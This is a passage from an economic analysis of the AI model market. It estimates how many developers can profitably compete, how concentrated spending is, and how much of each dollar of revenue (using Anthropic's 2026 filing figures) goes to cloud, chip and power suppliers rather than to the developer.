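Rivals hold down the price a developer can charge and take part of the remaining profit. The number of developers therefore affects both the capture rate and the leading firm's share. Dozens of companies now offer capable language models, but three receive nearly all the money businesses spend on connecting models to their own software. Anyone forecasting for 2030 has to judge whether that group will grow or shrink.

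### Why training costs favour a few large sellers

Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* why the market might end up with very few sellers. Training a general model costs a developer a great deal before it has sold anything. Adapting the model to a field such as medicine costs much less, and running it for one more customer costs very little. A developer can also spread the cost of training over many industries by selling the same model to hospitals, banks and software companies.

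Suppose a developer spends $3 billion training a model that it will sell for a year, and each contract review or similar job costs $4 to run. If it sells 100 million jobs, training adds $30 to each, for an average cost of $34. The average cost falls to $10 at 500 million jobs and $5 at 3 billion. A developer selling 3 billion jobs could therefore charge $6 and make a profit, while one selling 100 million at that price would lose $28 on each.

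The small developer would still accept $6, because it has already paid for training and each sale brings in $2 more than the cost of running the model. Prices can therefore stay below most developers' average cost until some of them can't pay for their next model. Korinek and Vipra reported that in late 2024 many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

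The number of developers that can break even is limited by

number of developers ≤ total sales × margin ÷ training cost of each developer.

The margin is the share of sales revenue left after running costs. If developers together sell $100 billion of AI a year, keep a margin of 50% and each spend $10 billion a year on training, the market can support five of them. But a new competitor usually lowers the margin. If total spending on AI stays the same whatever the price, and each developer chooses how much to supply, the margin is one divided by the number of developers. Three developers would then have a margin of 33% and earn about $11 billion each before training, just enough to pay for it. A fourth would reduce the margin to 25% and each developer's earnings before training to about $6 billion, so all four would lose money.

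| Total yearly sales | Training cost of each developer | Room for, at a 50% margin | Room for, if entry lowers the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 5 | 3 |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 1 | 1 |
| $300 billion | $30 billion | 5 | 3 |
| $540 billion | $30 billion | 9 | 4 |

More expensive models reduce the number of developers only if training costs grow faster than sales. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the largest models roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. Sales have recently grown faster. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in its report *2026* (2026) that businesses' spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in a year to $177 billion.

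That growth may already be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that AI spending by customers of the payments company Ramp rose only 1.65% in October 2026, equivalent to about 22% a year. If sales grew at that rate while training costs tripled, the ratio of sales to training costs would fall by about 60% within a year. One month of data from one company's customers is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, but the calculation shows how quickly the answer could change.

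Menlo Ventures counts $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on developing models this year, but much of that revenue goes to companies that build products on top of the models. 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* that Menlo puts the three largest developers' share at $122.7 billion and spending on model development at $102.5 billion. That is only about $1.20 for each development dollar, and the three still have to pay for running the models. Consumer subscriptions, which these figures leave out, would improve the ratio.

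### Scarce inputs, user data and mergers

A newcomer with enough money for training still needs chips, data and researchers. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and experienced colleagues, so Korinek and Vipra expect newcomers to have to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Data has become harder to collect too. In one study they cite, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, but Google and Meta can draw on data from their own platforms. Developers can replace some of the missing data with AI-generated text, but this takes more computing power, which is also scarce.

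Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. In many of those markets, several companies lost money for years until one or two won most of the users and began to earn monopoly profits, a process economists call tipping. People joined a social network because their friends had, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when other people start using it, which makes tipping less likely in AI.

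Learning from users could still help the leader, since a developer with more customers gets more data to improve its models. But Korinek and Vipra think this data is not the main reason models improve. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that it can even favour the firm that is behind, if each additional batch of data helps much less than the one before. A lead in automated research is a more serious route to tipping, because it would improve the model directly.

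Combining stages of the supply chain in one company could also affect how many developers share the market. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models, rents out computing power and puts its models into Gmail and its office software. Such a company could charge rival developers more for computing, or make its own model the default for its customers. It could also lower prices, because it doesn't have to pay another company's markup at every step. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs have already pushed small developers to join with large ones. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology, an arrangement close to a takeover.

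### Quick entry and open-weight models

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated the first draft of their paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. One of them was Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok-2 reached the top three on a widely used ranking within 17 months of the company's founding.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in a 2026 policy brief that the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of their models on the market rose from 22 to 453. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same period, or by about half each year.

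The OECD also counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price. The number has risen from two to eight in three years, and developers typically keep this position for only a few months. This is good evidence of competition, but it does not mean that eight developers compete for the hardest work, because a cheap, fairly weak model can be the best at its price. The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it.

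Open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on prices. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so any company with suitable chips can run one and sell access to it, and the price cannot stay far above the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese developer released in January 2025, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for the OpenAI model closest to it in reasoning. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

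Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index of general capability, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and its cost was close to theirs. Running the index's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 was less than half as fast as Sol. Moonshot soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. A developer can therefore publish a model close to the frontier and still be unable to take many of the leaders' customers.

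Share prices around the two releases fit this account. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% after DeepSeek R1, apparently because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. After Kimi K3 they fell by 4.6%, while shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI fell by 35%. Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga concludes that open models move profits from one part of the industry to another, and that developers with established customers, computing capacity and other products are the best protected. The evidence is suggestive at best, because other major news moved markets over the same days.

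Open models now process 19% of the tokens that American businesses use, up from 11% a year earlier, but their share of spending has fallen from 6% to 4%. The gap between use and spending is almost entirely due to price. Businesses pay an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, according to 岳's account of the Menlo report. At those prices, 19% of use comes to about 4% of spending.

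Open models can strongly affect other developers' prices even when they receive a small share of spending. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. A buyer can use the open model's price to negotiate with its current supplier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds that closed developers cut prices after each major open release. In Zhu's data, though, list prices for the same model hardly fell, so much of this pressure probably leads to cheaper new models and private discounts.

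### Why spending is concentrated among so many sellers

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the equivalent of moving from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. It concludes that the market is correcting itself. More recent data on business spending show concentration rising. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of what businesses pay for direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. By these figures, the index rose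 from about 2,800 to 4,100, the equivalent of moving from 3.6 equal-sized firms to 2.5.

Menlo has an interest in showing Anthropic doing well, and its estimates draw on a survey of only about 400 American decision-makers. But spending can become more concentrated even as the number of sellers rises sharply, because newcomers that sell only cheap, routine AI take little revenue from the leaders.

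Many buyers also keep more than one supplier. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI from any company. So at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, about half of those that paid for AI. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, had 6.3% of Ramp's customers, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian expects this to become a three-way race that forces prices down.

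A company that pays two suppliers may still find it hard to drop one of them. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a small survey of companies that use AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision. Of 75 companies that had OpenAI's platform, 52 used it as their main system for running agents. Only 17 of the 45 with Anthropic's platform did the same. OpenAI therefore seems stronger as the platform companies build on, even though they spend more on Anthropic's models.

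Building on one model makes it harder for a company to switch to another. The company may spend months adjusting its instructions, safety checks and agents to suit a model, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that different wordings of the same instruction can change which model performs best. If the company switched, it would have to redo some of this work, even if the new model had the same benchmark scores. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that without some friction of this sort, price competition would drive developers out of the market.

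### Concentration among the firms that use AI

AI could also change how many banks, retailers or law firms share their own markets, but that is separate from how many developers share the AI market. For example, a single developer might supply a thousand competing law firms. Only concentration among developers determines the leading developer's share in the windfall calculation.

*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models the firms that use AI. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, these firms cut their costs and take customers from smaller rivals, but some smaller firms also adopt AI and win customers back. While few firms use AI, the large firms' gains outweigh those of the smaller adopters, and concentration rises. Once about 15% of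 firms have adopted it, further adoption lowers concentration. Firooz and colleagues put current US adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

They compare this with data on listed companies, measuring AI adoption by job advertisements that ask for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, an industry whose share of such advertisements grew by one standard deviation more than average also had about 30% more growth in the concentration score. From 2019 to 2025, there was almost no relationship between the two. The model predicts this near its turning point, but it would also happen if AI had stopped affecting concentration. To support the prediction of a fall, the data would have to show concentration dropping in the industries that adopt AI fastest.

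Less concentration may not bring lower prices for these firms' customers. In the model, cheaper AI raises the average markup at every level of adoption, because firms that use AI cut their costs by more than they cut their prices. In both periods of the data, markups also grew faster in industries that adopted more AI. In the windfall calculation, an AI user's higher profit counts as a buyer's gain and does not reduce what a developer has already captured.

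The model can't be used to estimate the number of developers because it assumes a very large number of small AI producers, each with its own product. Concentration among users still matters somewhat to developers, since a very large customer can bargain harder. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If a few hundred of these businesses moved to another supplier together, market shares could change within months.

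### What a crash could do

Many developers depend on investors to pay for their next model, so a financial crash could remove some of them quickly. Wheeler (2026) argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in American railways would give the strongest AI companies a chance to take over weaker ones, and that regulators need to act before it happens.

US railway construction peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP (Fortune, 2026), and a financial panic followed in 1873. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. That concentration took about 30 years, and Fortune counts three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, so the history is better evidence that repeated crashes concentrate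 an industry than that a single crash does.

Kshirsagar thinks a crash could do more lasting harm to competition in AI than in railways. Railway track lasted for decades, so later owners could buy it cheaply and use it. Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years. A newcomer that bought a bankrupt developer's chips would then be using obsolete equipment to compete against companies like Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which can keep buying new chips with profits from their other businesses.

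This argument is convincing for training the largest models, but less so for running existing ones. A two-year-old chip can still run a good open-weight model, and a buyer who paid very little for it could sell the output cheaply. Kshirsagar accepts that open models could be the useful asset that a crash leaves behind. Because chips are short-lived, the survivors would also soon have to replace their own, so their advantage would come from having cash rather than from having bought early.

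Many consolidated railways struggled to pay their debts, while farmers kept most of the benefit of cheaper transport. Railways charged by weight and distance, knew little about which farms were most profitable, and faced regulators who limited their prices. AI companies can see more of what their customers do and can sell competing products, so Kshirsagar expects them to capture more of the gains they create.

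A crash would raise the surviving developers' shares of the market but reduce the total profit. In the example at the start, developers earned $1 trillion and the leader took 40%, or $400 billion. If a crash halved the total and left the leader with 70%, its profit would fall to $350 billion. The leader would gain from consolidation only once demand had recovered.

### Signs to watch

Market shares are the easiest sign to follow, provided they measure spending and not users or tokens. A leader that kept more than half of all spending through several rounds of new models would be good evidence of tipping. A single year's share is not good evidence, since Google lost more than half of its share of business spending in one year. Data from a single platform is not good evidence either. *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google's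 models overtook Anthropic's in spending on OpenRouter on 30 November 2026, but that was one day's result in a marketplace where switching is unusually easy.

Shares of sales also understate the leader's share of profit. Suppose sales total $100 billion, the margin before training costs is 50%, and each developer spends $10 billion on training. With Menlo's shares of 55%, 31% and 9%, the leader earns $17.5 billion, the runner-up earns $5.5 billion and the third developer loses $5.5 billion. The leader has 55% of sales but 76% of the two profitable firms' combined profit.

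The capability gap between the first- and third-ranked models shows whether buyers would have a real alternative to the leader if the runner-up failed or also raised its prices. In November 2024, the third-ranked model was 50 points behind the leader in the ranking Korinek and Vipra used, which is based on people comparing two models' answers to the same request. A 50-point gap means people would prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time, which is a weak reason to pay several times as much. If the gap widened over several generations of models, the leader could charge more. But an average score can hide a large difference on the most valuable work, and rankings of released models leave out any better models that developers keep for their own use.

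Switching costs are harder to observe. An analyst can check how much spending moves in the months after a rival releases a better model, and whether customers get discounts when they renew. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for customers who have used up the tokens they bought, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible. If Anthropic's customers stay anyway, they either find it hard to leave or think its models are worth the price. Only the difficulty of leaving would protect Anthropic after a rival caught up. Even if switching costs are high, overall profits may not be, because developers may give away much of the later profit in initial discounts to win customers.

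An exclusive contract for computing power matters most when chips are scarce and the contract keeps rivals from getting them. Some contracts restrict the developer instead. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra thought this gave Microsoft power over OpenAI rather than holding back OpenAI's competitors. Businesses have since come to spend more on direct access to Anthropic's models than to OpenAI's. A contract that reserved most new chips for one developer for several years would be a much stronger sign that fewer developers will share the market, though the chip maker or cloud company might take most of the resulting profit by charging more for the contract.

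## Subtracting what chip makers and cloud companies keep

A developer with high prices and few rivals can still earn very little if its suppliers also charge high prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure, going by the figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Cloud companies, chip makers and power suppliers each keep part of that money as profit, and the windfall calculation has to subtract those profits.

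### Where a dollar spent on Claude goes

Anthropic rents almost all of its compute. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Much of its compute money goes first to cloud companies. One of the largest, Amazon Web Services, earned an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $17.77 billion on sales of $45.98 billion in the third quarter, or 39 cents per dollar of sales (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026).

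Cloud companies spend much of what they receive on chips. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, or 67% of revenue. It pays other companies to manufacture its chips and supply memory for them. 字母榜's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication, puts the operating margin of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix at 80%. The article's figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and others, imply that its net profit is roughly half its revenue.

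The table follows one dollar of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, assuming a cloud company with AWS's margin supplied all the compute. The other assumptions are that 20 cents is spent on Nvidia equipment and 4 cents on electricity, and that Nvidia's suppliers keep half of what they receive and power companies a tenth.

| Stage | Receives | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 cents | −3.3 cents, or 8.5 before donation matching |
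| Cloud company | 58.2 cents | 22.5 cents |
| Nvidia | 20 cents | 13.4 cents |
| Nvidia's suppliers | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |
| Power companies | 4 cents | 0.4 cents |

Anthropic's loss includes $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. The windfall calculation subtracts gifts in its last step, so this step uses Anthropic's profit before those charges, 8.5 cents. Everyone else's profit is 38.8 cents, which gives Anthropic about 18% of the total, compared with the half that developers got in the worked example near the start of the report.

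The 18% is a rough estimate and probably somewhat low. AWS's margin covers its whole business, including older services that may be more profitable than renting out AI chips. Some of the cloud company's 22.5 cents is also the ordinary return on its data centres, which the calculation counts as a cost. Subtracting 7 cents for that return would raise Anthropic's share to 21%.

The table counts only the chips used up in earning that dollar. Comparing total profits instead would give developers a far smaller share, because Nvidia's operating profit in one quarter was more than four times Anthropic's entire revenue. But Nvidia's customers pay now for chips they will use for several years, and most of those chips will serve other companies.

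### Why the scarcest stage gets the profit

Suppose a customer will pay $100 for a job that needs a model, a data centre and chips, and that each costs $10 to supply, leaving $70 of profit to divide. If many companies can supply the model and the data centre but only one makes suitable chips, competition holds the prices of the first two to $10 each and the chip maker can charge $80. If good chips are plentiful and only one model can do the job, the model's developer gets the $70 instead. When two stages each have a single supplier, those suppliers have to bargain over the profit.

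A stage can also be profitable because it is hard to expand. SK Hynix has competitors, but a new memory factory takes years to build, so when demand jumps, every memory maker can raise its price. These profits shrink once new factories open, while a chip maker whose product has no good substitute can keep its profits for longer. Nvidia seems to have benefited from both limited supply and a lack of good substitutes.

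CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, has neither advantage. It made a net loss of $626 million on revenue of $2.575 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 字母榜 reports. Interest on its borrowing for chips and data centres was $640 million, so it roughly broke even before interest. Being in the AI supply chain is not enough to earn a large profit.

Nvidia's position may be weakening slightly. It expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, down from 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). On sales of $130 billion, a three-point fall would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion a quarter. If the cause is more expensive memory, that money is going to memory suppliers and none of it will reach developers.

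### Anthropic's profit, adjusted profit and net loss

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, goes through the version Anthropic filed on 2 November, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The first-quarter costs and profits below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

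| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| The same as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | −$1,667 million | $974 million | −$567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's spending on compute equaled 55% of its revenue in the first half of the year, down from 160% in 2025. The share fell because Anthropic sold much more while paying for capacity it had ordered in advance. In the third quarter it ran short and bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If the premium was 50%, a guess, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or 10% of its revenue.

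The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay and the non-cash donation charges. They include the expensive short-term compute, which is the main reason the margin fell from 19% to 15%, although adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. An estimate of what AI earns can reasonably leave out the donations, but it should subtract share-based pay, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash, and the new shares reduce other shareholders' stakes. Share-based pay was roughly $1.1 billion in the third quarter, and subtracting it from adjusted profit gives the 8.5 cents in the first table.

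Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $5 billion, and the shares it could receive rise in value to $15 billion. The company records a $10 billion loss because it now owes something worth $15 billion, though it has paid out no cash. The loss appears because investors think the company is worth more. Estimates of operating returns should exclude it, although existing shareholders give up part of the company when the lender converts.

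字母榜 reports that financial documents that emerged in June 2026 show OpenAI had total costs of about $34 billion in 2025, including $19.2 billion for research and development, and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its 2025 results were much worse than Anthropic's in 2026, but they are poor evidence about OpenAI's current margins, because Anthropic's margins changed a lot within a few months.

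### Cloud companies with profits but little cash

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the year to September 2026, but its free cash flow was −$42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026).

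| Company | Period | Spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Latest 12 months | about $211 billion | −$42.4 billion |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Latest quarter | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Latest quarter | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Oracle | 12 months to August | $75.7 billion | −$28.7 billion |

A company can report record profits while its cash runs down, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. If a cloud company pays $60 billion for chips that it expects to use for six years, its accounts show a cost of $10 billion a year, even though it pays the cash much sooner. If the chips are useful for only three years, the yearly cost should have been $20 billion, and the early profits were overstated.

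If the 20 cents for Nvidia equipment is based on a life twice as long as the real one, the true cost was 40 cents and the cloud company's profit falls from 22.5 cents to 2.5. Nvidia has already been paid either way, so its accounts are a better guide to its gains from the boom so far than AWS's accounts are to AWS's gains.

But Nvidia still bears some of the risk. By October, it had committed to buy $390 billion of goods and services from its suppliers, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. It has also promised to buy up to $36 billion of cloud services from some of its customers and to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations tied to a data-centre project that OpenAI will rent. If demand for AI disappoints, Nvidia could have to spend some of the profit it has booked on meeting these commitments.

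### How a contract fixes the cost before the revenue arrives

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276 billion with three cloud companies: $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The last of these contracts runs to 2036. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the computers, and it can end a contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic doesn't have to pay for capacity that a supplier hasn't yet delivered.

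Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and $69.8 billion of its own commitments falling due within a year.

Suppose a developer expects revenue of $200 billion, signs contracts for $110 billion of compute and has $50 billion of other costs.

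| Revenue | Profit with a fixed compute bill | Profit if the compute bill moved with revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $160 billion | $0 | $22 billion |
| $200 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $58 billion |

With fixed costs, a 20% shortfall in revenue wipes out the profit, and 20% more revenue than expected doubles it. The doubling requires the developer to have spare capacity to serve the extra customers. Anthropic has usually been short of compute, so it would have had to buy more at short notice and kept less of the extra revenue.

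Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest rate is normally 9%, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $10 billion of postponed rent would grow to $15.6 billion after five years. Operating profit is calculated before interest, so the costs deducted to calculate it understate what suppliers eventually receive.

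### The revenue needed to cover $895 billion

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases add up to about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion falls before 2031 and almost all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The revenue needed to support them is

revenue needed = committed spending ÷ share of revenue that goes on compute.

The table uses 55%, the share in the first half of 2026, and a more comfortable 40%.

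| Period | Commitments, per year | Revenue needed per year at 55% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70 billion | $127 billion | $175 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116 billion | $211 billion | $291 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $30 billion | $54 billion | $75 billion |

Over the full term, Anthropic would need about $1.6 trillion of revenue at 55%, or $2.2 trillion at 40%. The difficult part comes before 2031, which spreading the $895 billion evenly over 19 years would hide. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic would need to average 2.6 times that from late 2027 to the end of 2030. That increase is modest compared with its recent growth, but it would be very large if growth stalled.

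If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $80 billion, the next year's commitments would leave $10 billion to cover all other costs. Those costs, excluding donations, took a third of revenue in the third quarter. At that share, Anthropic would lose about $16 billion. It could afford that for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit before its share sale in November. From late 2027, the commitments alone would exceed revenue by $36 billion a year.

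Some of the $895 billion is firmer than the rest. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which counts only signed contracts for computing power, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancellable. OpenAI has signed for $730.4 billion, mostly on undisclosed terms. But a growing developer will keep signing new contracts, so existing commitments understate its future costs. The figure after 2030 is low mostly because Anthropic hasn't yet ordered the chips it will use then.

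Anthropic would not earn a windfall by meeting the target either. If it had revenue of $211 billion and spent 55% of that on compute and a third on other costs, it would make a profit of about $25 billion a year, or 2% of the current windfall threshold.

### Whether the developers' part will grow

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its costs to fall as it replaces short-term compute with long-term capacity. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that other companies run for it. The cloud company's margin was the largest profit in the worked dollar, and Anthropic no longer pays it on this capacity. But Anthropic takes on more of the risk that the chips will stand idle or go out of date, and part of the cloud company's margin was payment for carrying that risk.

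Competing chips could also lower Anthropic's costs. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, with software that decides which work goes where (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If it could replace the 20 cents of Nvidia equipment with equally good chips that cost as much to make but sold at half Nvidia's margin, they would cost 10 cents. Who keeps the other 10 cents depends on who owns the alternative chips. Google and Amazon can keep most of the saving by charging Anthropic nearly as much as it would pay to use Nvidia's chips. Anthropic gets the saving only if they compete hard for its business.

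A developer that designed its own chips would be in a stronger position. Sacra reports that Anthropic has a chip team of 15 people; Nvidia's operating expenses are $9.2 billion a quarter. Even with its own designs, Anthropic would need a manufacturer and memory, and those suppliers could raise their prices.

There are equally good reasons to expect the developers' share to shrink. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell competing AI products and could keep scarce chips for themselves. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements last 20 years, with annual price rises and no cap on the fuel costs passed on to it. Its Broadcom chip leases last only five years, so it could still be paying for power long after the chips it was meant to run are obsolete.

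The long-term contracts could raise or lower the share of profit that developers keep, depending on the future price of compute. If compute stays scarce, a developer that fixed its price in 2026 will pay less than its rivals and keep some of the profit that would have gone to suppliers. If the industry builds too much, newcomers will rent cheap capacity while the developer keeps paying the old price. Anthropic removed the unit prices from the contracts it published, so outsiders can't tell how good a deal it got.

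The worked dollar gives a simple way to follow the outcome. Suppliers' profits came to about two thirds of compute spending, and Anthropic's other costs to a third of revenue. If both proportions hold, and c is the share of revenue that goes on compute,

developers' part = (2 − 3c) ÷ (2 − c).

By this calculation, developers would get 18% of the profit if compute cost 58% of revenue, as it did for Anthropic in the third quarter, and 37% if it cost 48%, as in the second. They would get half if compute cost 40% of revenue, so that each dollar spent on compute brought in $2.50. Anthropic brought in $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter, its best, and $1.72 in the third.

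A developer could reach $2.50 quickly by training fewer new models, since training uses much of its compute, but it would be unlikely to stay there. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from versions of Claude released in the previous six months, so a developer that cut back on training would soon have little that customers would pay a high price for.

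## Estimating how fast a windfall could arrive

How soon an AI developer could earn a windfall depends mainly on how fast its sales grow. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Nolan reports that its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. This was the first time Anthropic had added less revenue in a quarter than in the one before, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which covers its accounts since the end of 2024.

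### How fast sales are growing now

Quarterly revenue figures hide changes within the quarter that run-rate figures can show. Anthropic's run-rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). It was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

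Sales therefore grew by only 9% over August and September together, then by 14% in October alone. The first pace is equivalent to 14% a quarter and the second to 48%, while actual growth over the three months was 25%. A forecast that extends "current growth" depends heavily on which of these quarterly rates the forecaster chooses.

Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) notes that no outside party has verified the $81 billion figure. Anthropic warned investors that run-rate growth would slow, possibly sharply. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October figure fits that so far.

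OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Growth then seems to have stalled. The company's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The report attributes this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2.

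These figures come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has declined to explain how it calculates its run-rate. The two flat months show that a developer's growth can drop from nearly 50% a quarter to about zero within weeks, though they don't establish that it will stay there.

### How fast large companies have grown before

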